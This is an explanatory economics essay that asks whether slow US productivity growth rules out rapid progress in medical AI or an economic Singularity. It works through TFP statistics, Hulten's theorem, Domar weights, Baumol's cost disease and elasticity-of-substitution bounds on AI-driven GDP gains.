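# Economic Stagnation and Rapid Technological Progress in Single Sectors

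## The productivity slowdown, the Singularity and the question

Economists judge a country's long-run progress largely by its productivity, the amount it produces from a given quantity of labor and equipment. American productivity grew quickly from about 1920 to 1970 and more slowly for most of the half-century that followed. Productivity growth slowed in other rich countries too. Some writers conclude that innovation has brought smaller gains to the economy as a whole since about 1970 than before, a claim called the great stagnation thesis. Some computer scientists, by contrast, expect artificial intelligence to set off a period of ever faster technological progress, called the Singularity.

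These two ideas seem to conflict. Computers, the internet and mobile phones all spread after 1970, yet the economy grew more slowly than it had when refrigerators were spreading. A forecast of runaway growth looks hard to reconcile with that record, and perhaps so does a forecast of very rapid progress in a single field. For example, someone may expect medical AI, meaning AI used in drug discovery, diagnosis, treatment and biomedical research, to produce new cures at several times the present rate. Slow growth in the whole economy may or may not be a reason to doubt that forecast, depending on what productivity statistics measure.

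### Two measures of productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Suppose a bakery makes 10,000 loaves in 1,000 hours one year and 10,300 loaves in 1,000 hours the next. Its labor productivity has risen from 10 loaves an hour to 10.3, or by 3 percent. The increase could come from a better method or just from more ovens, and the labor productivity figure would be the same in both cases.

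Total factor productivity (TFP) separates the two. TFP growth is the growth of output that growth in labor, capital and other measured inputs does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) − (labor's share of costs × growth of labor)

If the bakery's equipment grew by 6 percent and equipment makes up a third of its costs, the extra equipment accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points of output growth. Hours did not change, so the remaining 1 percentage point is TFP growth.

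The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same calculation for private business, adjusting for the education and age of the workforce. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labor productivity rose 2.2 percent in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of that, changes in the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8 (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding).

TFP is the usual, though rough, measure of technological progress. Because it is the part of output growth that labor and capital don't account for, it also picks up economies of scale, better management and the movement of workers and money between firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) adds that any error in measuring labor or capital becomes an error in TFP.

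### The great stagnation thesis

The thesis takes its name from *The Great Stagnation* (Cowen, 2011), a short book by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen argued that the American economy had lived since the seventeenth century on "low-hanging fruit": free land, immigrant labor and powerful new technologies. Most of that fruit had disappeared over the forty years before the book came out, he wrote, and the country had reached a "technological plateau".

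As part of his evidence, Cowen calculated that median family income would have been above $90,000 by the time of his book if it had kept growing at its early postwar rate. A reviewer for the Cato Institute replied that output per person had grown fairly well after 1973, so any explanation for the slow growth of median income has to be consistent with that. This is a good objection, because a family's income depends on how a country divides its output as well as on how much it produces, and a shortage of inventions directly affects only the amount produced.

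Productivity is the better test, and Cowen relies on it too. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* covers a 2011 debate in which Cowen pointed to much slower TFP growth since 1973. He called the technology sector "wonderful" but said it was struggling to make up for losses in health care, energy and schooling. Cowen's own account therefore includes one sector that advances rapidly in a slow economy.

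Robert Gordon of Northwestern University assembled a much longer statistical record in the book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon 2016) summarizes the argument that some inventions matter far more than others, and that a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity and the internal combustion engine, made the following decades exceptional. Output per hour grew by 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, by 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. It doubles in about 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in about 43 years at the 1970–2014 rate. Education and added capital contributed roughly the same amount in all three periods, so nearly all of the difference comes from TFP, which grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two.

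Gordon thinks invention has continued, but describes growth since 1970 as "dazzling and disappointing". It has been dazzling in entertainment, communication and information processing, and disappointing in most other things people care about, such as food, housing and transport. *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from the book, estimates that all household and business spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology made up only about 7 percent of US GDP in 2014. Gordon counts medicine among the disappointing areas. In Gordon's chronology, antibiotics, chemotherapy and the main procedures for coronary artery disease date from 1940 to 1970, and progress has been slower since. Anyone who expects rapid gains from medical AI is therefore expecting progress in medicine to speed up.

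Gordon forecasts that output per hour will grow by 1.20 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. The forecast starts from the average of 1.38 percent for 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, then subtracts 0.18 points because educational attainment is rising more slowly. Gordon treats the decade from 1994 to 2004, when offices replaced paper with software and productivity grew by 2.26 percent a year, as a one-time event and excludes it. Including it would raise the forecast to about 1.4 percent. Gordon's bleakest number, growth of 0.3 percent a year in the median person's disposable income, also subtracts for retirement, inequality and public debt, so it is a poor guide to what Gordon expects of technology.

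### The American record up to late 2026

"Stagnation" in this debate means slow productivity growth, not zero growth. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, found that output per hour in the total economy still rose by 0.97 percent a year from 2006 to 2016, down from 1.75 percent a year from 1970 to 2006.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these average annual growth rates for private businesses outside farming:

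| Period | Labor productivity (%) | TFP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, gives more recent quarterly figures. Labor productivity in nonfarm business has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. American productivity growth is therefore no longer slow by historical standards, and arguments from stagnation now rely mainly on the record before 2020.

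Annualized figures make productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 look more dramatic than it was. The agency first put the annualized rate at 3.6 percent and then revised it to 4.9 percent, mostly because output was larger than it had estimated. Productivity rose by about 1.2 percent during the quarter, which would amount to 4.9 percent if repeated for four quarters. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, it rose by 2.4 percent. Quarterly growth also varies a good deal. The first estimate for the opening quarter of 2026 was only 0.8 percent, as Fleming (2026) noted in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for The Productivity Institute, a British research organization. Fleming smooths out such swings and puts the trend at 2.5 percent, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. Fleming also raises a possible flaw in the data: if official benchmarks leave out unauthorized immigrants who are still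 working, the estimates are biased, and an undercount of hours would overstate productivity.

The recovery is also weaker in TFP, which reflects technology more closely than labor productivity does. TFP grew 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly below its 0.9 percent average since 1987. Over the longer run, too, TFP supports the case for stagnation better than labor productivity does. The Congressional Research Service calculates that between 1950–1999 and 2000–2024, average labor productivity growth fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 percent a year, while TFP growth fell from 1.4 to 0.9 percent.

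Gordon's forecast has been too low so far, although the comparison is rough. The forecast covers the total economy, while the quarterly figures cover only nonfarm business, which makes up about three-quarters of GDP. In the slow years after 2006, Gordon's series grew about half a point a year less than the official one. Subtracting half a point from the 2.3 percent growth rate since 2019 still leaves a rate well above the forecast 1.20 percent. But the forecast runs to 2040, and an earlier period of strong growth, in the decade that Gordon set aside, has already ended.

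Gordon documents a decline in growth in Western Europe and the richer economies of East Asia, as well as in the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports that the International Monetary Fund attributes more than half of the fall in world growth this century to slower TFP growth. An explanation based only on American schools or regulation is therefore incomplete. The acceleration since 2019, however, is a finding about the United States and does not show a recovery across the rich world.

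### The Singularity, from intelligence to economic growth

The term "singularity" is older than the argument for one. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technological progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make. Good thought that someone would probably build one within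 the twentieth century. No one did, but the missed date does not refute his reasoning. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later took up the argument in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and drew the darker conclusion that such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are tools of rabbits.

Good's argument is about what machines can do. It does not cover prices, wages or output, and it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would make an economy grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) turned it into the hypothesis that rapidly improving computation and AI might cross a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements spread through the economy. Nordhaus also proposed tests for an approaching Singularity, and in 2015 they gave no sign that it was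 near.

In the economic sense, the Singularity is a transition in which technological progress and economic growth keep accelerating far beyond any past rate. An economy that grows by a steady 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years, and it can do so indefinitely without a Singularity. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before (35 years, then 17.5, then 8.75), the total time would approach 70 years but never pass it, so output would in theory become infinite 70 years from the start. No real economy can do that, and the equation would stop describing the economy long before then. The remaining question is how high the growth rate would climb before something held it back.

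### Three readings of "rules out"

The claim that slow growth rules out rapid progress in medical AI, or a Singularity, has three possible meanings, and each requires different evidence.

1. *Impossibility.* An economy that grows slowly cannot contain a sector that improves very fast.
2. *Evidence.* It can, but slow growth makes such a sector less likely.
3. *No transformation.* The sector may improve as fast as anyone hopes, and it will still not change the growth of the whole economy very much.

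Computing is a counterexample to the claim that an economy cannot stagnate while one sector advances rapidly. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, a period that includes four decades of the productivity slowdown. Cowen and Gordon accept that digital technology advanced quickly in those decades, so the great stagnation thesis does not depend on denying it. The example does not explain how large a fast sector can become, or how fast it can improve, before overall productivity growth has to rise.

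Treating slow growth as evidence is more reasonable, but its strength depends on how much fast progress in medical AI would change the growth of the whole economy. Suppose slow growth has a 90 percent chance of appearing if medical AI is making little progress, and an 85 percent chance if it is advancing fast. A person who starts at even odds and then sees slow growth should lower the probability of fast progress from 50 percent to about 49. If slow growth instead had a 10 percent chance of appearing when medical AI is advancing fast, the probability would drop to 10 percent. A small sector probably resembles the first case, because its success would barely change total growth. Slow growth could also be indirect evidence if its cause affects medicine along with the rest of the economy. *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon, 2018), for instance,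 lists diminishing returns to drug innovation as one aspect of the slowdown.

AI could succeed greatly in medicine without transforming the economy. Nordhaus points out that rapid productivity growth in computers "has no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", since people cannot eat electronic output and most production still needs labor, energy and materials. But the past record alone cannot establish that medical AI will follow the same pattern, because it might take a larger share of the economy than computing did or speed up research in other fields.

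We also need to decide in advance how much change counts as a transformation. Suppose better medicine raised economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year for a decade, after which growth returned to 2 percent. The country would end up about 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, not counting the value of longer and healthier lives. That is an enormous gain by the standards of economic policy, but it is not a Singularity, because growth rose once and then stopped rising.

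## How sector gains add up to the economy's growth rate

A slow-growing economy can contain a fast-growing sector because the economy's TFP growth is a weighted sum of TFP growth in its sectors. The smaller a sector's weight, the faster its TFP can grow without raising the total much.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Evsey Domar proposed the weights in 1961, and Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that they give the right total under certain conditions. Hulten's theorem is:

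economy's TFP growth = the sum, over all sectors, of (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × sector's TFP growth

Economists call the fraction in parentheses the sector's Domar weight. If a sector's sales equal 2 percent of GDP and its TFP rises by 10 percent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the economy's TFP growth.

Sales are the right measure of a sector's size because a productivity gain saves all inputs, including those bought from other firms. When TFP rises by 1 percent, the sector can make the same output with about 1 percent less labor, equipment and materials. In a competitive market, the sector's costs roughly equal its sales, so the saving is worth about 1 percent of its sales. The rest of the economy can then use the freed inputs.

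Domar weights usually sum to more than 1. Suppose a farmer sells $40 of wheat to a baker, who turns it into $100 of bread, and the two make up the whole economy. GDP is $100, because the price of the bread already includes the wheat. Total sales are $140, so the weights sum to 1.4, with 0.4 for the farmer and 1 for the baker.

The extra 0.4 belongs in the total, even though it looks like double counting. If the farmer and the baker each raise their TFP by 1 percent, the baker gets 1 percent more bread from the same ingredients and labor. The baker also has 1 percent more wheat, which adds another 0.4 percent because wheat makes up 40 percent of the baker's costs. Bread output therefore rises by 1.4 percent, which matches the total calculated from the weights. If the farmer and the baker merged, the new firm would have a weight of 1 and TFP growth of 1.4 percent, so the total would stay the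 same.

The theorem is exact only for small changes, because it uses the weights at a single moment. Over decades the weights change, and the fastest-improving sector's weight often shrinks. The formula can fail for very large gains. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. With fixed weights, the formula would imply that total output rises without limit.

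Hulten also assumed competitive markets, in which a price matches the cost of making one more unit. This assumption often fails in medicine, because a company can sell a patented pill for far more than it costs to make. When prices and costs differ, total output also changes as workers and equipment move between sectors. The formula leaves out this effect, so it is less accurate for pharmaceuticals than for a more competitive market such as wheat.

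The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does a similar calculation each year for private business. According to its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), TFP grew fastest in 2024 in retail trade, at 6.0 percent, followed by agriculture, at 4.2 percent. Retail's TFP growth added 0.71 percentage points to the growth of private business output, about two-thirds of TFP's total contribution, while agriculture's added only 0.09 points. Dividing each contribution by the industry's TFP growth gives a weight of about 12 percent for retail and 2 percent for agriculture.

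### The spread across American industries

The newest figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sources of labor productivity, 2025* (2026), cover 19 industries. TFP rose in 7 of them and fell in 12. It rose most in wholesale trade, by 3.7 percent, and fell most, by 2.6 percent, in "other services", a category that includes repair shops, hair salons and laundries. A year earlier, TFP had risen in 13 of 21 industries (the agency then also listed durable and nondurable manufacturing separately).

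| Industry | TFP growth, 2025 (%) | TFP growth, 2024 (%) | Annual average, 2019–2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 3.7 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Information | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Professional and technical services | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
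| Educational services | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Mining | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Management of companies | −0.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Construction | −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Administrative and waste services | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Accommodation and food services | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Manufacturing | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
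| Utilities | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Retail trade | −2.3 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Other services | −2.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

In the same year, TFP in nonfarm business as a whole rose 0.8 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March. Overall TFP can therefore grow modestly while TFP falls in most industries and rises rapidly in a few.

A single year's productivity growth is a poor guide to technological progress. Retail went from the fastest-growing industry by productivity in 2024 to the second slowest in 2025, even though retailers had not lost any of their know-how. When customers buy less, a shop still has its building and most of its staff, so output per unit of input falls. Averaging over several years removes some of this noise and narrows the spread between industries. From 2019 to 2024, average annual growth ranged from −1.4 percent in other services to 3.0 percent in the management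 of companies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026).

In some industries, labor productivity grows faster than TFP. In the information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, labor productivity rose by 7.6 percent in 2025, while TFP rose by 1.9 percent. Most of the difference came from using more equipment and purchased services per hour of work.

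### The computer industry

FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) shows that the TFP index for American makers of computers and electronics rose from 16 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, an average of 6.3 percent a year.

This index uses the gross-output measure, which compares everything the industry sells with all the inputs it uses, including the parts and services it buys. Economists also use a value-added measure, which subtracts purchased inputs from output and compares what is left with labor and capital alone. Jones and Tonetti, for example, use this measure. The value-added measure gives a higher growth rate for the same progress.

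For example, suppose a company buys $50 of parts and sells a computer for $100, so its value added is $50. Then its gross-output TFP rises by 6.3 percent. From the same inputs it now makes computers worth $106.30 at the old prices. The parts still cost $50, so value added has risen from $50 to $56.30, or by 12.6 percent. The general rule is:

value-added TFP growth = gross-output TFP growth ÷ (value added ÷ sales)

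If purchased inputs make up about half of the computer industry's sales, its productivity growth could be 6 percent a year when measured by gross output and nearly 13 percent when measured by value added. The industry's contribution to the economy's productivity growth is the gross-output rate times the Domar weight (sales divided by GDP), or the value-added rate times the industry's share of GDP (value added divided by GDP). Multiplying the value-added rate by the Domar weight would overstate the contribution by a factor of about two.

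Calculating the contribution of computers and electronics requires the industry's weight, which we can estimate roughly from two official breakdowns. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Major Industry Contributions to Output*, manufacturing as a whole subtracted 0.07 percentage points a year from private business growth between 2007 and 2019. In the agency's later release, manufacturing without computers and electronics subtracted 0.12 points, so computers and electronics must have added about 0.05 points a year. Their TFP grew by 1.8 percent a year over the same period, which implies a Domar weight of about 3 percent (0.05 ÷ 1.8). Because the published figures are rounded, the true weight could be anywhere between about 2 and 3.5 percent, and the two releases may also differ because of revisions.

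With a weight of 3 percent, the contribution from 1987 to 2017 is:

- on the gross-output measure, 3 percent × 6.3 = 0.19 percentage points a year
- on the value-added measure, 1.5 percent × 12.6 = 0.19 percentage points a year

TFP in private business has grown by about 0.9 percent a year since 1987, and computers and electronics supplied roughly a fifth of that growth, a large share for one industry. But the industry's own TFP rose sixfold in 30 years, and this directly raised private business TFP by only about 6 percent. This estimate of the industry's contribution is probably too low, because it uses the industry's weight from 2007–2019, and the industry was likely a larger part of the economy in the 1990s. With a weight of 5 percent, the contribution would be about 0.3 percentage points a year.

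Even 13 percent a year is far below the 53 percent annual fall in the cost of computation that Nordhaus found. Nordhaus tracked the price of one standard task over a longer period, while the 13 percent figure covers a whole industry that also makes radios, measuring instruments and medical scanners, not all of which improved as fast as processors. Averaging with slower-improving products can thus remove much of a breakthrough technology's effect on its own industry's statistics, and the industry's small weight in the economy then reduces the effect further. The same could happen to an AI system that designs drug molecules well, since designing molecules is only part of what a drug company does.

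TFP growth in the computer industry has also slowed, from about 11 percent a year in the 1990s to less than 1 percent a year from 2010 to 2024. Some of that slowdown may appear only because official price indexes miss improvements in quality. In the official figures, the industry's TFP growth fell from 6.8 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 1.8 percent in 2007–2019. At a constant weight of 3 percent, this lowered the economy's TFP growth by 0.15 percentage points.

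Over the same two periods, TFP's contribution to private business growth fell from 1.24 to 0.56 points a year, a drop of 0.68. Computers and electronics thus account for a little over a fifth of the drop. The contribution of manufacturing as a whole, including computers, fell from 0.64 points to -0.07, a drop of 0.71, which is slightly more than the whole decline. Changes in the other industries' contributions nearly cancelled out.

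### How much progress a slow economy can hide

The same formula also works in reverse. Dividing a contribution to the economy's growth by a sector's weight gives the TFP growth that the sector would need to make that contribution:

sector's TFP growth = contribution to the economy's TFP growth ÷ sector's Domar weight

Suppose the economy's TFP grows by 1 percent a year. How fast a sector could progress without showing in that figure depends on how large a contribution counts as showing. The smallest contribution that would register reliably is 0.1 points, because official growth rates are given to one decimal place. A contribution of 0.5 points is about the difference between the strong 1990s and the weak years from 2007 to 2019. With a contribution of 1 point, the sector would account for all of the economy's growth.

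| Sector's Domar weight | TFP growth that adds 0.1 points (% a year) | TFP growth that adds 0.5 points (% a year) | TFP growth that adds 1 point (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 2% | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 5% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 18% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The largest numbers in the table are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem assumes small changes, not a sector that doubles or triples its productivity every year. The smaller numbers are more reliable. A sector with a weight of 0.5 percent could improve by 20 percent a year, which would multiply its productivity by six in a decade. The computer industry took three decades to do that. The sector's gains would add 0.1 percentage points to the economy's growth rate, too little for anyone to detect in the total.

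A much larger effect than that could go unnoticed in a single year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP contributed −0.5 percentage points to private business growth in 2020, 3.7 in 2021, −1.0 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2023. With swings that large, even an extra half point would be hard to notice until it had lasted several years.

Rapid progress in a large sector, by contrast, would noticeably raise the economy's growth rate. Americans spend about 18 percent of GDP on health care, so the last row of the table roughly describes the whole sector, from hospitals to nursing homes. Doubling its productivity in ten years would take TFP growth of about 7.2 percent a year and would add 1.3 points to the economy's annual growth. An economy growing by 1 percent a year could contain such a sector only if all the others together subtracted 0.3 points a year for a decade. Industries sometimes subtract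 from the total, but rarely by much for long. From 2007 to 2019, the largest drag from any one industry was 0.11 points a year, from nondurable manufacturing, and gains elsewhere more than offset it.

The actual figures for health care are far from that scenario. From 2019 to 2024, TFP in health care and social assistance grew by 0.7 percent a year and added 0.09 points to private business growth, which implies a weight of about 13 percent. Private business excludes government and nonprofit hospitals, so this weight is not directly comparable with the 18 percent. If TFP in the industry had grown by 5 percent a year instead, it would have added about 0.65 points, raising TFP's total contribution from 0.9 to about 1.5 points a year, a difference large enough for economists to notice.

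Slow growth is therefore good evidence against a recent productivity boom across all of American health care, at least one that the statistics record, but very weak evidence against a boom in one small part of medicine, such as drug design.

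## Why a fast-improving sector loses weight in the economy

When a sector improves quickly, its products get cheaper. Unless customers buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, the sector's sales shrink relative to GDP, which reduces its weight in Hulten's theorem. Slowly improving sectors then take a growing share of spending and labor because their relative costs rise, which economists call the Baumol effect.

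### Baumol's argument

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the Princeton economist William Baumol divided the economy into "progressive" activities, in which output per hour keeps rising, and activities in which it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labor. Air conditioner buyers don't care how many hours of work went into the product, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. Teaching is different because people often judge a school by its class sizes. A half-hour piece for five horn players is an even more extreme example, since it takes two and a half hours of labor however much technology improves.

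Suppose productivity rises by 2 percent a year in factories and not at all in orchestras. A factory can raise wages by 2 percent a year without raising its prices, because each worker produces 2 percent more each year. An orchestra has to offer similar raises, or its musicians will eventually leave for better-paid work. But they play no more music per hour than before, so the cost of a concert rises by 2 percent a year. After 35 years, a concert costs twice as much relative to factory goods.

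What happens next depends on the customers, and Baumol worked out two cases. In one, people keep spending the same proportion of their money on each product. They then buy fewer and fewer concerts relative to factory goods, and concerts may eventually almost disappear, as large houses full of servants did. In the other, people insist on the same ratio of concerts to factory goods. More and more workers must then move into music, and the economy's growth slows:

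economy's growth rate = r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt)) = r × share of workers in the progressive sector

Here r is the growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector, t is the number of years, e is about 2.718 and K is the starting ratio of other workers to progressive-sector workers. If a fifth of workers start in the progressive sector, K is 4. With r at 10 percent, the economy's annual growth is then 2 percent at first, 0.8 percent after ten years and 0.3 percent after twenty.

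Baumol also claimed that an activity's technology largely determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly, but this claim has held up less well. His 1967 article lists retailing among the slow activities, yet according to Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity in American retailing grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. A slow sector can become faster, and the Baumol effect doesn't predict which sectors will be slow in the future.

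### Fifty years in a two-sector economy

Baumol's two cases are points on a scale, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one product's price falls by 1 percent relative to another's, customers buy about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they keep the ratio of quantities fixed, and at σ = 1 they keep their spending shares fixed. Between 0 and 1 they buy more of the cheaper product but spend a smaller share of their money on it. Above 1 they spend a larger share on it. In symbols:

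new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (relative price)^(1 − σ)

The spending ratio is spending on the fast sector divided by spending on the slow one. The relative price is the fast sector's price divided by the slow sector's, and it starts at 1.

In a hypothetical economy that uses only labor, productivity grows by 10 percent a year in the fast sector and 0.5 percent in the slow one, and the fast sector starts with 20 percent of spending. Its relative price falls by 8.6 percent a year, to 0.405 of its starting level after ten years. If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs (σ) is 0.5, the ratio of fast-sector to slow-sector spending falls from 0.25 (20 ÷ 80) to 0.25 × 0.405^0.5 = 0.159, which gives the fast sector 13.7 percent of spending. With these shares as weights, the economy's growth rate falls from 2.4 percent to about 0.137 × 10 + 0.863 × 0.5 = 1.8 percent.

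| Year | Fast sector's share, σ = 0.5 (%) | Economy's growth, σ = 0.5 (%) | Fast sector's share, σ = 1.5 (%) | Economy's growth, σ = 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 28.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 38.2 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 49.2 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 70.5 | 7.2 |

Over the 50 years, productivity in the fast sector rises 117-fold, but with σ = 0.5 total output rises by only 90 percent. Total output would have tripled if the fast sector had kept its 20 percent share throughout, and it would have risen more than ninefold with σ = 1.5.

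When σ = 0.5, total growth falls by more than two-thirds even though the fast sector improves by 10 percent every year. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this for a decline in invention. By year 50 people consume 15 times as much from the fast sector as at the start, and 56 percent more from the slow one, even though its products have become relatively expensive.

With σ = 1.5, growth accelerates throughout the example but can never exceed 10 percent, the fast sector's own rate. Shifting weights can therefore speed up an economy's growth, but a Singularity would also require the fast sector's own growth rate to keep rising.

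### Evidence from American industries

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the argument on data for American industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries with slow technological progress, as Baumol predicted. Real output in these industries also fell relative to that of other industries, so customers responded to the higher prices, which suggests that σ is above 0. But Nordhaus and others have documented that several services with almost no productivity growth still took a growing share of employment or value added. If σ were above 1, higher prices would have reduced their share.

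Rising incomes could also explain part of the growing share of services. People may want more education and restaurant meals as they get richer, whatever happens to prices, and Baumol thought that demand for both retailing and higher education responds strongly to income. The growth of services therefore does not establish the value of σ. Fast-improving industries can lose weight both because relative prices change and because incomes rise.

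Computers are a harder test because their price has fallen so far. Jones and Tonetti track the share of private business income that is a return on the computers businesses use, not the sales of computer makers. This share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000 but pay a smaller share of their income for it. Jones and Tonetti read this as a sign that σ is below 1.

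However, the decline is much smaller than a low σ alone would produce. Suppose computers had become 20 percent cheaper relative to everything else every year for 20 years, and had done the same tasks throughout. With σ = 0.3, their share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent. A final share of 3.0 percent would require a σ of about 0.92.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, cheaper machines reduce capital's share of income, but machines also take over new tasks from people, which offsets the reduction. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, capital's share of private business income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 percent. The calculation relies on a rough measure of automation, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. With half the measured automation rate, their estimate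 of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The record of computers is consistent with either a σ only slightly below 1 or a much lower σ combined with a steady supply of new uses. In either case, if people keep finding new uses for a technology, its weight in the economy can hold steady for a while or even grow, as it did for computers in the late 1990s.

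### What infinite productivity would be worth

When σ is below 1, one group of tasks can add only a limited amount to GDP, even if it becomes infinitely productive. The case of σ = 0.5 is like a journey in two legs. If a leg that takes 2 percent of the travel time becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes 98 percent as long as before, so a driver can make at most 1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02 times as many trips in a day.

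Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula. Let X be the output of the tasks that will improve, Z the output of all other tasks and Y GDP. A standard way of combining them is:

1/Y^n = a/X^n + b/Z^n, where n = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group is, and n is positive whenever σ is below 1. The derivation has three steps.

1. In a competitive economy, a group's share of total cost equals its term's share of the sum. If the improving tasks have cost share s, then a/X^n = s/Y^n and b/Z^n = (1 − s)/Y^n.
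2. As X grows without limit, a/X^n shrinks to zero. The other term stays the same, because Z has not changed.
3. This leaves 1/(new Y)^n = (1 − s)/Y^n.

Rearranging the last line gives:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third.

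| σ | GDP gain from infinitely productive software (%) | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 6.2 | 238 |

These are one-time gains in the level of GDP. Even the 50 percent gain, spread over 20 years, would add only about 2 percentage points a year to growth during that time. Jones (2026) gives a reason for such modest numbers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

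The results depend heavily on σ, especially near 1. With σ = 0.9, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 20 percent, and infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply it by 38. The blog Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but it gives a gain of 35 percent at σ = 0.3 and a doubling of GDP at σ = 0.5.

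The formula also leaves out a potentially large gain, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If cognitive work became free, the people who now do it could move to the remaining tasks. Suppose they all did, along with any equipment they used, and were as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place. The output of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or 1.5. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by 78 percent instead of 19 percent (1.5 × 1.19 = 1.78).

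A full move of that kind is unlikely in the short run. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. The figures in the table are therefore too low mainly for an economy that has had time to adjust.

### How well economists know σ

Most of the direct evidence concerns capital and labor. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, businesses use more machines per worker, and σ measures how strongly they respond. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. They averaged 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience.

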